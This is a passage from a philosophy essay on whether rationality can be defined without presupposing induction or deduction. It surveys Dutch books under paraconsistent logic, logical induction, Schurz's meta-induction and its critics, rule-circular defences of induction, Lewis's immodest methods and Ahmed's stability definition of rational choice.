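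So an agent that violates modus ponens badly enough fails a test that is defined without the rule. But the table has four rows only because classical logic allows no others. Graham Priest's *logic of paradox* allows a statement to be both true and false. His main examples are sentences such as "this sentence is not true", which seems to be true if it is false and false if it is true. In this logic, the negation of such a statement is also both true and false, and an "or" statement is true, though possibly also false, if either of its parts is true.

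Now let A be both true and false and let B be only false. "Not-A or B" is then at least true, because not-A is. If bets pay on anything that is at least true, the agent collects £1 on each of its first two bets and owes nothing on B, so it gains 70p overall. With this fifth row in the table, the loss is no longer certain. The agent's prices also make sense as a whole, for instance if it thinks this fifth case has a probability of 30 per cent.

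The result depends on how the bookmaker settles bets on statements that are both true and false. Williams (2013), in *Probability and nonclassical logic*, calls the correct return on a £1 bet on a statement the "pragmatic loading" of that statement's status. If a bet on such a statement returns nothing or 50p, the agent again loses at least 30p in every case. Because the agent collects this return twice in the fifth case, it escapes a sure loss only if the return is at least 65p. More generally, Jeff Paris proved in 2001 that, whatever the loadings, an agent escapes every Dutch book exactly when its credences are a weighted average of the returns in the cases that might obtain. This gives the ordinary laws of probability when the cases are classical, and different laws when they are not.

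The payoffs therefore depend on a logic. Whoever lists the possible returns has already decided which inferences are safe, and the Dutch book expresses that decision as a loss of money. If the target argument is modus ponens, defining rationality as "cannot suffer a sure loss" is circular in content once "sure" means "in every classical case".

Some philosophers prefer to assess credences by their distance from the truth rather than by monetary losses. James Joyce argued in 1998 that credences are defective if some other set would be more accurate in every possible case. The agent's credences of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 have this defect in classical logic. One can score a set of credences by adding up the squared distance of each from 1 if the statement is true, or from 0 if it is false. When A and B are both true, the agent scores 0.27, while credences of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6 would score 0.24. The second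 set is also closer to the truth in the other three classical cases. But where A is both true and false and B is only false, the agent scores 0.27 and the second set 0.44, provided that full belief is the ideal attitude to A in that case. Williams shows that Joyce's original argument, like the betting argument, carries over to other logics once someone has specified the ideal attitudes.

The two arguments can also conflict. If the ideal attitude to a half-true statement is half-confidence, but bets on it return nothing, an agent with perfectly accurate credences is open to a Dutch book. Williams notes that the conflict disappears if the ideal attitudes and the returns match, but leaves open whether they should. In *Nonclassical Probability, Convex Hulls, and Dutch Books*, Gil Sanchez, Gyenis and Wroński think the usual notions of a bet and a Dutch book are of doubtful use outside classical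 logic, and propose two new ways to understand Dutch books there.

In practice the book still has some force against Priest's followers. Few of them think that "it is raining" has a 30 per cent chance of being both true and false, and anyone who gives that possibility no weight will lose 30p to the bookmaker. But the book can't persuade someone who thinks the fifth row is a real possibility.

Avoiding guaranteed loss also doesn't require induction. The mirror-image reasoner at the urn obeys the laws of probability, so no bookmaker with no more information than the reasoner can be certain of winning money from it.

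### Logical induction

For finite minds, the Dutch book test also demands too much. The trillionth digit of pi after the decimal point either is 7 or is not, and mathematics settles which. An agent that no bookmaker could ever exploit would have to be certain of the answer, although an agent that hasn't done the calculation would sensibly say 0.1. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a weaker test for such agents in *Logical Induction* (2016). Their criterion has four parts:

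- **The market.** The reasoner publishes a price between 0 and 1 for sentences every day, and its prices represent its credences. A share in a sentence is worth £1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false.
- **The deductive process.** A program lists more and more sentences as established, day by day, and never withdraws one.
- **Plausible worlds.** On any day, these are all the ways of marking every sentence true or false that respect the meanings of "not", "and", "or" and "if" and that mark the sentences listed so far as true.
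- **Traders.** These are programs that buy and sell shares in response to the prices. Only efficient ones count, meaning that their running time must not grow faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

The value of a trader's holdings in a plausible world is its cash plus what its shares pay in that world. A trader *exploits* the market if these values, taken over all days and all the worlds plausible on each day, have a lower limit but no upper limit, so that the trader risks a bounded sum and stands to gain without bound. A gambler who keeps doubling the stake after every loss doesn't count, because there is no limit to what the gambler might owe. A reasoner satisfies the criterion, and is called a *logical inductor*, if no efficient trader exploits it. "Logical Induction" proves that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process.

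Most of the proofs of its properties show that if the prices lacked the property, some trader could get rich. Suppose the deductive process has listed "A" and "if A then B", but the price of B stays below 0.9 forever. A trader can buy one share in B each day. Because B is true in every plausible world, each purchase gains at least 10p and risks nothing, so the trader's total gain has no upper limit. The price of B must therefore rise towards 1.

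By extending this reasoning, Garrabrant and colleagues proved *limit coherence*. Each sentence's price settles down to a limit, and the limits obey the laws of probability, with 1 for everything that the deductive process's theory proves and 0 for everything it refutes. They also proved *Occam bounds*. If the theory doesn't refute a sentence φ, then

limiting price of φ ≥ C × 2^(−κ(φ)),

where κ(φ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints φ, and C is a positive constant that is the same for every sentence. Likewise, if the theory doesn't prove φ, the limiting price is at most 1 − C × 2^(−κ(φ)). The reason is roughly that a trader can divide a fixed sum among all sentences, with more for those that have short programs, and will exploit any market that prices them too low.

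This is the closest a guarantee against loss comes to Occam's razor, but it still falls short. The bound sets a minimum price for simple sentences but doesn't require them to have higher prices than complicated ones. Because the constant C may be tiny, the bound allows complicated sentences to have the higher prices among the sentences anyone will ever consider. Program length also depends on the choice of reference machine, as it did for Legg and Hutter.

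The definition assumes modus ponens from the start. B was certain to pay in the example because every plausible world respects the classical meaning of "if". If A could be both true and false in some plausible worlds, B could be false in some of those worlds, and the trader who kept buying B would risk unlimited losses.

The deductive process supplies the rest from outside. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the criterion, describes this process as a theorem prover for a "trusted" theory. The criterion doesn't specify which theory to trust. If a young-earth creationist adds "the earth is six thousand years old" to the process's list of sentences, and nothing else on the list contradicts it, traders who bet against the sentence lose in every plausible world and its price rises to 1. The resulting market satisfies the criterion as fully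 as one built from a geologist's list. By the substitution test, a logical inductor's confidence in its axioms is therefore no evidence for them.

The guarantee also applies only over an infinite number of days. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that changing the prices on any finite number of days does not affect whether a market satisfies the criterion. A reasoner could price "2 + 2 = 5" at 99p for a million days and still be a logical inductor. The criterion does show well how a finite reasoner can improve on a theorem prover. A logical inductor learns to predict many theorems before the prover reaches them, and this ability follows from the definition without being written into it.

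### Why mixing predictions works

The remaining guarantee compares a reasoner's predictions with those of its rivals. Some comparison seems unavoidable, because any predictor that follows a definite rule and answers yes or no, including an inductive one, will be wrong every time on some sequence of events. In that sequence, each event is the opposite of what the rule predicts.

Copying the rival with the best record doesn't solve the problem. Suppose one rival always predicts 1 and another always predicts 0. If every outcome is the opposite of what the copier predicts, the copier is wrong in every round, while one of the two rivals is right at least half the time. Sterkenburg, in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, explains that every other yes-or-no strategy can fail in the same way, but that a reasoner can avoid this by hedging. A prediction of 0.5 is off by only 0.5, whatever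 the outcome.

The standard hedging method gives each rival a weight and predicts the weighted average of their predictions. If a rival's errors so far add up to L, its weight is e^(−ηL), where η is a small number that determines how fast the weights respond to errors. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, in *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (2006), prove that with *m* rivals and *n* rounds, whatever the sequence of events,

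total error of the mixture ≤ total error of the best rival + (ln *m*)/η + η*n*/8.

The proof relies on the total weight of the rivals. Whenever the mixture predicts badly, rivals with much of the weight must have predicted badly too, so the total shrinks. But the total cannot fall below the weight of the best rival, which stays high if that rival has made few errors. The mixture can therefore have only a limited number of bad rounds beyond the best rival's. This reasoning holds whatever the events are and whether or not they follow a pattern.

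The best choice of η is √(8 ln(*m*)/*n*), and the mixture's error then exceeds the best rival's by at most √(ln(*m*)/(2*n*)) per round. With 10 rivals and 1,000 rounds, η is about 0.136 and the difference is at most 0.034 per round, or 34 points in total. After those rounds, a rival whose total error is 50 points higher than the best rival's has about a thousandth of the best rival's weight.

| Number of rivals | 100 rounds | 1,000 rounds | 100,000 rounds |
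|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.107 | 0.034 | 0.003 |
| 1,000 | 0.186 | 0.059 | 0.006 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.263 | 0.083 | 0.008 |

For the bound to hold, the error in each round must lie between 0 and 1, and the scoring method must be convex, meaning that an average of two predictions never scores worse than the average of their scores. The set of rivals must be finite and fixed, and every rival's prediction must be available before the mixture makes its own. Setting η also requires knowing the number of rounds in advance. If that number is unknown, η can shrink as the rounds go by, but the bound roughly doubles.

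A reasoner who must answer yes or no can choose at random, using the mixture's prediction as the probability of "yes". The bound then applies only to its expected score, and only if the events don't react to its choices. Gerhard Schurz, a philosopher who has applied these results to induction, prefers to have a team of reasoners answer. If the mixture predicts 0.7, seven members out of ten answer "yes". The guarantee then covers the team's average score, even against an adversary, though a single member could still do very badly.

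### Schurz's argument for induction

Schurz calls the weighted mixture *meta-induction*, because it applies induction to the track records of methods. Ordinary induction, which he calls *object-induction*, applies it to events. Schurz (2023), in *In Search for Optimal Methods*, sets out his argument in two steps:

1. Mathematics shows that meta-induction is optimal among the methods a reasoner has access to, in every possible world.
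2. Experience shows that object-inductive methods have so far predicted better than horoscopes, guesswork and other alternatives. Meta-induction therefore favours object-induction.

The first step revives an idea of Hans Reichenbach, who conceded to Hume that nobody can show that induction will succeed, but argued that it will succeed if any method does. His argument failed because a clairvoyant might predict a world in which ordinary induction finds no pattern. A meta-inductivist would notice the clairvoyant's record and start copying those predictions. The second step relies on past success, but Schurz argues that it is no longer circular, because the first step has justified trusting past success on separate grounds.

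The criterion "never trails the best accessible method by more than the bound" does better than most of the earlier candidates. It includes no clause about whether runs continue, and anyone who wants to predict well has a reason to adopt it. It excludes the mirror-image reasoner, who falls ever further behind the ordinary learner when the same event keeps happening. For the same reason, it excludes a mind that favours whichever method has failed most often. But it also excludes an ordinary learner who never checks how well other methods are doing. If events alternate between 0 and 1, a learner who bets on whichever outcome has been more common does no better than chance, while a rival who has spotted the alternation is always right. So under this criterion, "all sufficiently rational minds use induction" is true only of induction about methods, and whether those minds also expect the sun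 to rise depends on how well each method has predicted so far.

Schurz has also tried to justify deduction by its optimality. The review *Gerhard Schurz, Optimality Justifications* lists classical deduction among the kinds of inference he defends in a later book. He argues that a classical reasoner can translate what users of other logics say and so loses nothing by being classical. In the betting example, a classical bookmaker could treat "A is at least true" and "not-A is at least true" as two separate statements that may both hold, and would then agree that the agent might gain 70p. This translation makes it easier for the two to bet with each other, but it also means that the bookmaker no longer counts the agent as having rejected modus ponens.

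### Wolpert's objection

This guarantee is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorem because it limits the shortfall on each sequence separately and makes no claim about averages. The theorem applies to the mixture as much as to any other method, but methods with equal averages over all sequences can have very different worst cases. If the events are all 0, a method that always predicts 1 trails its opposite by a full point per round. A mixture of the two trails the better of them by very little per round on any long sequence.

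Wolpert (2023), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, accepts that meta-induction has an advantage but thinks it is limited, due to correlations among the errors that different methods make. He also points out that one method beats another under as many priors as it loses under. For example, if a meta-inductivist competes with an opponent who does the reverse, then for every prior that favours the meta-inductivist, another favours the opponent equally.

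Schurz replied in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem* (2023). He says the competition with the reverse method assumes that the meta-inductivist can't see what its opponent predicts. Once it can, the opponent joins the pool, and the meta-inductivist catches up with it wherever the opponent does best. Schurz also argues that averaging equally over all priors amounts to weighting all sequences equally. He is right about this. For example, averaging over every way of dividing probability among the eight three-bit sequences gives each one a probability of 1/8. Equal weights also give a probability of zero to the whole set of infinite sequences in which meta-induction outperforms inferior methods in the long run, although there are infinitely many such sequences and they are the only ones in which intelligent prediction has a chance of success.

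Wolpert also accused Schurz of favouring a prior that makes every frequency equally likely, as Laplace's rule does, and said that thousands of experiments in statistical physics contradict it. Schurz answered that he had never endorsed that prior and that his theorem needs no prior, which the text of the theorem confirms. Wolpert's objection still leaves the question of why a small worst-case shortfall is worth having. Someone convinced that events are random expects to gain nothing from it, and the mathematics gives that person no reason to want it.

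### Which rivals are in the pool

Sterkenburg's (2019) criticism is friendlier but more damaging. Sterkenburg concludes in the published abstract that Schurz's argument "comes remarkably close to its grand aim", but with two qualifications and an unsolved problem.

One qualification is that science must have been far more successful than its competitors. Suppose science has 30 per cent of the total weight and seventy astrologers have 1 per cent each. If science predicts rain and all the astrologers predict a dry day, the mixture gives rain a probability of only 0.3, even though science has the largest weight. Leah Henderson raised a related worry about how closely the mixture's predictions must match those of object-induction. Schurz replied in *Henderson on Meta-Induction and the Problem of Induction* (2023) that a much weaker match than she had supposed is enough.

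The other qualification is that Schurz's argument justifies following science only for now, since another method might have the better record next year. Schurz (2024), in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, accepts that new evidence could overturn the justification, because the same is true of every scientific theory. He takes more seriously the objection that the argument covers only the next event and not the indefinite future. To meet it, he extends the prediction game to distant events and defends modest generalisations, which treat the order of observations as irrelevant. He concedes that laws meant to hold for all eternity require principles beyond meta-induction. This seems a reasonable place to stop, since few people need a guarantee about eternity to justify everyday decisions.

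The pool of methods remains an unsolved problem. In a companion paper subtitled *The Pool of Strategies*, Sterkenburg argues that the guarantee must also hold when new methods are added along the way. Schurz has a theorem for growing pools, but it requires the number of methods to grow more slowly than exponentially. Growth has to be limited because if the number of rivals doubles every round, ln *m* grows in proportion to *n*, and the bound given by the formula stays at about 0.59 per round.

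That limit matters because a pool could contain one rival for every possible sequence of *n* bits, each of which recites its sequence. One of these rivals will be right every time. But whatever has happened so far, half of the weight is on rivals that predict 1 next and half is on rivals that predict 0, so the mixture always answers 0.5. It never learns, yet it still satisfies the bound. Meta-induction therefore learns from experience only if someone keeps most of the possible predictors out of the pool, much as a Bayesian learns only with a suitable prior.

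In *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*, Bakshi (2025) presses this point against Schurz's second step. He grants the first step for the sake of argument, then asks how anyone can pick out object-induction from the other methods to check its record. Schurz and Paul Thorn had suggested borrowing John Norton's view that background facts about each subject determine which inductions are good. Bakshi objects that Norton's view and Schurz's can disagree. On Norton's view, Marie Curie was right to infer that radium chloride crystallises in the same way as barium chloride, because known facts about crystals supported her. On Schurz's view, her inference would first have needed a better record than its rivals. Schurz denies that he needs a sharp definition of induction, and Sterkenburg similarly thinks it is enough to point to the scientific method and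 contrast it with horoscopes.

Bakshi's second problem is harder to avoid. For any method with a good record, there are others that have made exactly the same predictions so far but will diverge from it at some later date. He calls them Goodman methods, after Nelson Goodman, who posed a similar puzzle about induction. Because their records are equally good, meta-induction gives them all equal weight. Suppose a pool contains object-induction and 99 of its Goodman methods. If each diverges on a different day, at most one predicts that the sun won't rise tomorrow, and the mixture still gives sunrise a probability of at least 0.99. But the pool could just as well contain 99 that all diverge tomorrow and differ from one another only afterwards, and then the probability of sunrise is 0.01.

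Schurz would exclude the twins from the pool because their shortest programs are longer. Bakshi replies that this assumes the world favours simple methods, which is the kind of inductive assumption Schurz set out to avoid. This reply seems correct as far as it goes. By September 2025 the dispute had moved from the theorem to which methods belong in the pool.

A milder option than exclusion is to admit the twins with lower starting weights. The only change to the bound is that ln(1/*w*) replaces ln *m*, where *w* is the rival's starting weight. Suppose object-induction starts with half the weight and a million twins share the rest. Over 1,000 rounds with the same η as before, the mixture trails object-induction by at most 0.022 per round and any twin by at most 0.124. Every rival still has a guarantee, and the mixture still gives sunrise a probability of at least one half even if all the twins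 diverge from object-induction tomorrow. But the theorem would hold equally for someone who gave half the weight to one twin and had object-induction share the rest with the other twins.

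## Defining rationality by approval under one's own standards

Every criterion so far has required an outsider to choose something, whether the weights on the environments, the bookmaker's payoffs or the rivals admitted to the pool. One way to avoid this is to call a mind sufficiently rational if its methods survive scrutiny under its own standards. This criterion includes no rule of inference. It is also appealing for an independent reason, which is that people who find fault with their own method but keep trusting it seem irrational whatever the method is.

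The anti-inductive reasoner passes this test, because it takes its own record of failure as a reason to expect success. An ordinary learner who cites a long record of success seems to be in a better position, but it is hard to say why without relying on induction.

### Black's defence of induction and its mirror image

Hume argued that nobody could justify induction by reasoning. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* explains, he thought that a demonstrative argument would produce the wrong kind of conclusion and that a probable argument would be circular. In the 1950s Max Black replied that a circle of this kind can be harmless. Salmon (1957), in *Should We Attempt to Justify Induction?*, gives Black's argument roughly as follows:

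- In most past uses, under varied conditions and with true premises, the inductive rule has been successful.
- So, probably, it will be successful next time.

Under the rule in question, if most of the A's examined so far have been B, the next A will probably be B. The argument uses this rule but doesn't assume its reliability as a premise, so it is rule-circular. Black thought this distinction mattered because the rule could have failed when investigated. He reasoned that if a string of failures would have counted against the rule, a string of successes must count for it.

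Salmon answered by reversing the rule, so that if most of the A's examined so far have *not* been B, we infer that the next A will probably be B. Most past uses of this reversed rule have failed, so by the same rule its next use will probably succeed. This argument has the same form as Black's and uses the same observations.

Black's point that the investigation could have gone badly applies to both rules. In a world where runs usually broke, the reversed rule would usually succeed, so anyone using it would have to conclude that it was about to fail. An inductive reasoner in that world would lose faith in induction too. But in a world where runs usually continue, the reversed rule usually fails, which its user takes as evidence that it will succeed, so both reasoners find that their records support their own rules.

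Salmon notes that Black's version of the reversed rule is inconsistent. Suppose someone estimates the future frequency of each colour as one minus its past frequency. If half the balls so far were red, 30 per cent white and 20 per cent blue, the estimates are 50, 70 and 80 per cent, which add up to 200 per cent. But Salmon adds that other rules with the same general character are consistent, and the mirror-image reasoner at the two-colour urn follows one of them.

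Salmon objected that past successes are evidence for Black's conclusion only if the rule is correct, which is what the argument was meant to show. A sceptic could accept the whole record and still think that the successes were luck and that the rule would soon start to fail.

Rule-circular arguments still have defenders. Lipton, in *Tracking Track Records*, points out that scientific methods depend on scientific claims, since a measuring instrument is useful only if we have a theory of what it measures. If induction can evaluate the claims, it is hard to see why it can't evaluate the methods. *NMA Reliabilism and a Methodological Version of the Generality Problem* lists James Van Cleve among those who think rule-circularity need not be vicious. On Van Cleve's view, people whose inductions are in fact reliable can learn by induction that they are reliable, without having to know it beforehand.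 The anti-inductive reasoner learns nothing from its own argument, because its rule is unreliable.

This is a real difference between the two reasoners, but neither can detect it by asking whether they approve of their own method. If the difference is reliability, a definition of rationality should mention reliability, which raises the earlier question of which environments count. Barnett considers it an open question whether rule-circular arguments are defective. They are certainly poor tools of persuasion, because they can't rationally convince someone who doubts the conclusion, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* notes about a related kind of circular argument.

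P. F. Strawson tried to resolve the problem of induction by definition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* reconstructs his argument as follows. Being rational means matching one's confidence to the evidence. For a generalisation, that means having more confidence the more numerous and varied its favourable instances are, which is what using induction means. Rational people therefore use induction by the definition of "rational".

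Salmon's reply applies to any criterion that is circular in content. He took from Herbert Feigl a distinction between *validating* a practice, or showing that it follows accepted rules, and *vindicating* it, or showing that it serves some purpose. Inductive beliefs are reasonable in the sense that they follow accepted rules, but people want to be reasonable because they assume that it will help them reach the truth. Salmon summed up what Strawson's definition offers: "If you use inductive procedures you can call yourself 'reasonable'—and isn't that nice!" The definition doesn't connect following the rules with reaching the truth.

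### Modus morons

Haack (1976) argued in *The Justification of Deduction* that deduction has the same difficulty. The usual defence of modus ponens starts from the truth table for "if", on which "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. Suppose "A" and "if A then B" are both true. According to the table, if they are both true, then B is true. They are both true, so B is true. This last step itself uses modus ponens.

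Haack compared this with a defence of a bad rule she called "modus morons", which goes from "if A then B" and "B" to "A". Suppose both premises are true. By the truth table, if A is true, then B is true. B is true, so A is true. The last step this time uses modus morons, and in outline the two defences are equally good.

Four philosophers later used methods from natural deduction, a way of setting out formal proofs, to answer the challenge in *Deviant Rules*. Haack replied in *The Grounds of Logic* that she had never thought modus morons was a good rule, which is why she gave it that name. She was asking whether a circular defence could explain what is wrong with it.

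Most minds that tried modus morons would soon reject it. "If pigs fly, snow is white" is true by the truth table because snow is white, so modus morons gives the conclusion that pigs fly. Applied to "If pigs don't fly, snow is white", it gives the conclusion that they don't. Anyone who keeps the truth table and objects to contradictions will therefore find fault with the rule. Self-scrutiny can thus lead a mind to reject a standard that conflicts with its others, but the anti-inductive reasoner has no such conflict.

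Another way to avoid the circle is to use deduction and induction to justify each other. *On the Justification of Deduction and Induction* (2017) argues that a deductive argument justifies induction relative to one aim, and an inductive argument justifies deduction relative to another. Because the aims differ, neither justification is circular, although the paper doesn't claim to justify the two together. This may reassure someone who already trusts deduction or induction, but not someone who trusts neither.

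### Lewis's immodest methods

David Lewis made self-approval precise in *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971). Anyone with a method for estimating quantities can use it to estimate the accuracy of methods, including that one. Lewis called a method *immodest* if, by its own estimate, it is at least as accurate as any rival. He compared choosing a method to choosing among consumer magazines that also rank one another, where nobody could look up the best magazine without first choosing one to trust.

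Lewis thought a good method had to be immodest. Someone who trusts a magazine that rates a competing magazine more highly should take its advice and switch. But he didn't think immodesty was sufficient, because an unreliable method can also endorse itself. He borrowed the example of a fortune-teller who looked into her crystal ball to find out whether crystal gazing was reliable and saw the answer "Yes".

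The urn shows how little the requirement excludes. After three red balls, the ordinary learner gives red a probability of 0.8 and the mirror-image reasoner gives it 0.2. Suppose the penalty for a prediction is again its squared distance from the truth. The ordinary learner expects its own penalty to be

0.8 × (1 − 0.8)² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.032 + 0.128 = 0.16,

and expects the mirror-image reasoner's to be

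0.8 × (1 − 0.2)² + 0.2 × 0.2² = 0.512 + 0.008 = 0.52.

The mirror-image reasoner expects the reverse. In general, someone whose probability is *p* expects a penalty of *p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *q*)² for a rival who says *q*. The second term is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise, so nobody can expect a rival with a different probability to do better. The reasoner with the monkey prior, who stays at 0.25, passes too.

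| Who is estimating | Ordinary learner's penalty | Mirror-image reasoner's penalty | Monkey prior's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner (0.8) | **0.16** | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Mirror-image reasoner (0.2) | 0.52 | **0.16** | 0.16 |
| Monkey prior (0.25) | 0.49 | 0.19 | **0.19** |

The bold figure is the lowest in each row before rounding.

Lewis first found that immodesty excluded too much. He considered a family of methods that Rudolf Carnap had described. These add an imaginary sample of λ balls, evenly divided between the colours, to the balls actually drawn. With two colours, the probability of red after *r* reds in *n* draws is (*r* + λ/2)/(*n* + λ). If λ is 2, this is Laplace's rule. If λ is infinite, the reasoner never learns. If λ is 0, the reasoner projects the observed frequency and is certain, after a single red ball, that the next will be red. Lewis excluded negative values,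 which would have made some of the methods anti-inductive. With λ at −10, the probability of red after three reds is 2/7, which is the right answer for an urn that began with five balls of each colour.

Using Carnap's measure of squared error, Lewis proved that exactly one of these methods is immodest on any given evidence. When the sample is empty or all of one colour, it is the method with λ = 0, which he thought nobody could reasonably adopt. He concluded that the measure of accuracy probably needed to change. Stephen Spielman suggested that an estimate of accuracy should ignore circumstances the evidence has already excluded. *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty* (Lewis 1974) reports Spielman's proof that, with this change, every one of Carnap's methods is immodest on any evidence, so the test no longer singles out any of them.

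Other ways of scoring error make the test selective again, but not in a useful way. If the penalty is the plain distance from the truth, someone with credence 0.8 in red expects a penalty of 0.32 for themselves and only 0.20 for a person who is certain of red. For a single statement, only people with credence 0, 1/2 or 1 then pass the test. Philosophers call a scoring rule *proper* if everyone who obeys the laws of probability expects their own credences to do at least as well as any others, and many philosophers accept only proper rules.

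Blackwell and Drucker (2017), in *When Propriety Is Improper*, object that Lewis's argument doesn't support this restriction, because it shows only that people's credences should fit how they value accuracy. A person with credence 0.8 who cares about plain distance from the truth could change either her credence or how she values accuracy. If a theorist imposes a proper rule because it makes people immodest, the argument begs the question. In the terms used here, that choice of rule would be circular in motive.

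Wolfgang Schwarz would use improper rules for choosing a prior, so that a thinker's aversion to error favours one prior over the others. The test would then distinguish between priors, but someone would have to specify how averse to error a rational mind should be.

### Yudkowsky on recursive justification

Yudkowsky, who introduced the minds that say "it's never worked for us before", replied to them in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008). He admitted that he had no argument that starts from nothing. He advised treating "Should I trust Occam's razor?" as an ordinary question and answering it with everything one knows. That means asking how well the razor has worked, whether the universe looks like one in which it would work, and whether natural selection could have produced brains that reason reliably. This questioning has no final stopping point, and people have to do it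 with the brains they have.

He distinguished this from declaring some assumption beyond question, and from believing a sheet of paper on which someone has written that everything on the sheet is true and that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. Someone who believed the sheet could not explain how the claim about helium came to match the facts. By contrast, people can explain how creatures that learn from experience came to be roughly right about the world. He thought people could usually tell the two kinds of loop apart by common sense, although anyone attached to a bad one would call it good.

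Yudkowsky's argument shows that the lack of neutral ground is no reason to abandon induction. Anyone who demands a defence of induction that doesn't use induction is asking people to reason with less than they know. His approach also allows real corrections. He observes that people who give up a religion do so while still religious, for instance because they notice that their prayers go unanswered.

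But Yudkowsky's argument gives the anti-inductive reasoner no reason to change. The evolutionary story relies on induction from fossils and living animals, and a reasoner who accepted the facts could conclude that minds like its own were due for a success because they had died out so often. Yudkowsky himself raised a more general problem. He asked whether most minds would be wrong if they were generated at random and each settled into agreement with itself. He replied that human minds evolved and weren't generated at random. That is a good reason to trust human minds, but the trust then rests on their history, and self-approval alone would be worth very little. He seems to have accepted this, since he wrote that the point is "not to be reflectively consistent" but to win.

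### Goodman's mutual adjustment

Nelson Goodman made self-approval more demanding by having people compare their rules with their judgements about particular cases. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), he proposed that people should amend a rule if it leads to an inference they can't accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule they won't amend. He thought that when rules and inferences agree, both have all the justification they need. John Stuart Mill had earlier described something similar. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought particular inductions support the general principle that nature is uniform, which then makes each of them more certain.

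Goodman admitted that justifying rules by judgements and judgements by rules is circular, but he considered the circle virtuous. This process is fairly close to how people revise their views, and comparing rules with judgements can expose mistakes that they would miss by examining either alone.

Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett objected in *Justification and the Psychology of Human Reasoning* (1980) that people can approve bad rules under their own standards. Their main example was the gambler's fallacy, the belief that after a long run of red on a fair roulette wheel, black is more likely than usual. Many people judge individual cases this way, and many of them would endorse the general rule if someone stated it. Stich and Nisbett found the rule in a nineteenth-century logic textbook, which taught that the longer a face of a die fails to appear, the more likely it becomes. The textbook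 writer's rules and judgements agreed, but readers who paid extra to bet on that face could expect to lose money.

Defenders of Goodman can require people to consider everything else they believe, such as probability theory and the fact that one spin of a wheel doesn't affect the next. This would probably correct most gamblers, whose other beliefs conflict with the fallacy, but not the mirror-image reasoner, which already obeys the laws of probability and assumes from the start that the draws are connected. Stich and Nisbett suggested appealing to the considered judgements of experts. But then someone has to identify the experts, which is the same difficulty Hume had with true judges.

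### Ahmed's stability definition

Another approach is to ask whether an argument could make people disapprove of their methods, rather than whether they approve of them. The economist Itzhak Gilboa suggested that behaviour is irrational if he could hope to change it by explaining the theory to the person, and rational if it is likely to persist despite his preaching. Taken literally, this would count a person as rational for being stubborn. Arif Ahmed's *Rational choice* develops the idea into a definition that depends on whether a good argument exists, not on whether anyone is persuaded by it.

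Ahmed considers people who make several choices in a row, with no uncertainty about the results:

- **T** is a decision tree, which sets out the choices and where each of them leads.
- **T∗** is the set of all final outcomes in the tree.
- **C(S)** is the set of options that the person would be willing to take from a set S.
- **C∗(T)** is the set of outcomes that the person might reach by following their own dispositions through the tree.

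A person is rational if, for every tree T,

C∗(T) ⊆ C(T∗).

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. In words, rational people's choices never lead them to an outcome they would have rejected if they had chosen directly from all the outcomes.

In one of Ahmed's examples, a guest choosing between two amounts of wine always takes the larger, but given a choice of none, one or two glasses, the guest wants exactly one. At a party, the host offers a first glass, and then a second to anyone who accepted the first. Here C(T∗) contains only "one". A guest who accepts the first glass will also accept the second, so C∗(T) contains "none", "two" or both, but not "one". Either way, the guest's own choices prevent the outcome the guest wanted. If the host had offered beforehand to limit the guest to one glass, a guest with foresight would have agreed, even though the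 guest was already free to decline the second.

The guest can appreciate this argument without accepting anybody else's view of how much to drink. It shows that the guest needs to change something, but not what. The guest could solve the problem either by learning to stop at one glass or by deciding that two are fine.

Ahmed's definition permits more than most economists would. Suppose a woman will accept one volt of pain for $2, and a second volt for another $2, but won't accept two volts for $4 in a single step. Her preferences are cyclic, since she prefers one volt and $2 to no pain and no money, two volts and $4 to one volt and $2, and no pain and no money to two volts and $4. If she is offered the volts one at a time, she will end up with two volts and $4, even though she would rather have no pain and no money. But if she would have been content with either paid outcome when choosing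 among all three, then C∗(T) lies within C(T∗), and nobody can show her that she went wrong by her own standards.

The usual objection to circular preferences is the *money pump*, a series of trades that gives people back what they started with but leaves them with less money. In the version Ahmed discusses, Alice holds A and can make up to three trades on successive mornings, paying a cent each time for something she prefers. If she works backwards from the last morning and compares outcomes two at a time, she makes all three trades and gets A back, three cents poorer. Ahmed replies that Alice could look at all four possible outcomes, see that paying three cents to get A back is the only one she finds unacceptable, and refuse the first trade. Her preferences and her way of planning together lead her into the pump, and she can change how she plans.

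Ahmed treats the "self-torturer" puzzle similarly. Each week for 100 weeks, a man can accept an unnoticeable increase in permanent pain in return for $10,000. He prefers to take every step but would never choose the final state, wealth with constant agony. Ahmed considers these preferences rational, provided that the man refuses at some point.

The definition rules out some patterns of choice. If someone takes apples when the alternative is bananas, and takes apples when the alternative is cherries, then apples must be acceptable when all three are on offer. The guest broke this rule by choosing two glasses over one and over none, but finding two unacceptable when offered the full range. The definition becomes stricter when Ahmed extends it to uncertain outcomes. Suppose a coin toss will bring a prize on heads and a choice between tea and coffee on tails. Someone plans to choose tea if the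 prize is a book and coffee if it is a record. If they make the same choice whenever the coin has landed tails, whatever the prize was, they will break one of the two plans.

Even so, Ahmed's standard permits a great deal. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about pain on every future day except Tuesdays, and thought him obviously irrational. Ahmed answers that even if the man has no reason for his indifference, that doesn't give him a reason to give it up. The standard also permits the mirror-image reasoner at the urn, which updates by Bayes's rule. The bets it makes after seeing three red balls are therefore the ones it would have planned in advance, and it never frustrates its own ends as it sees them.

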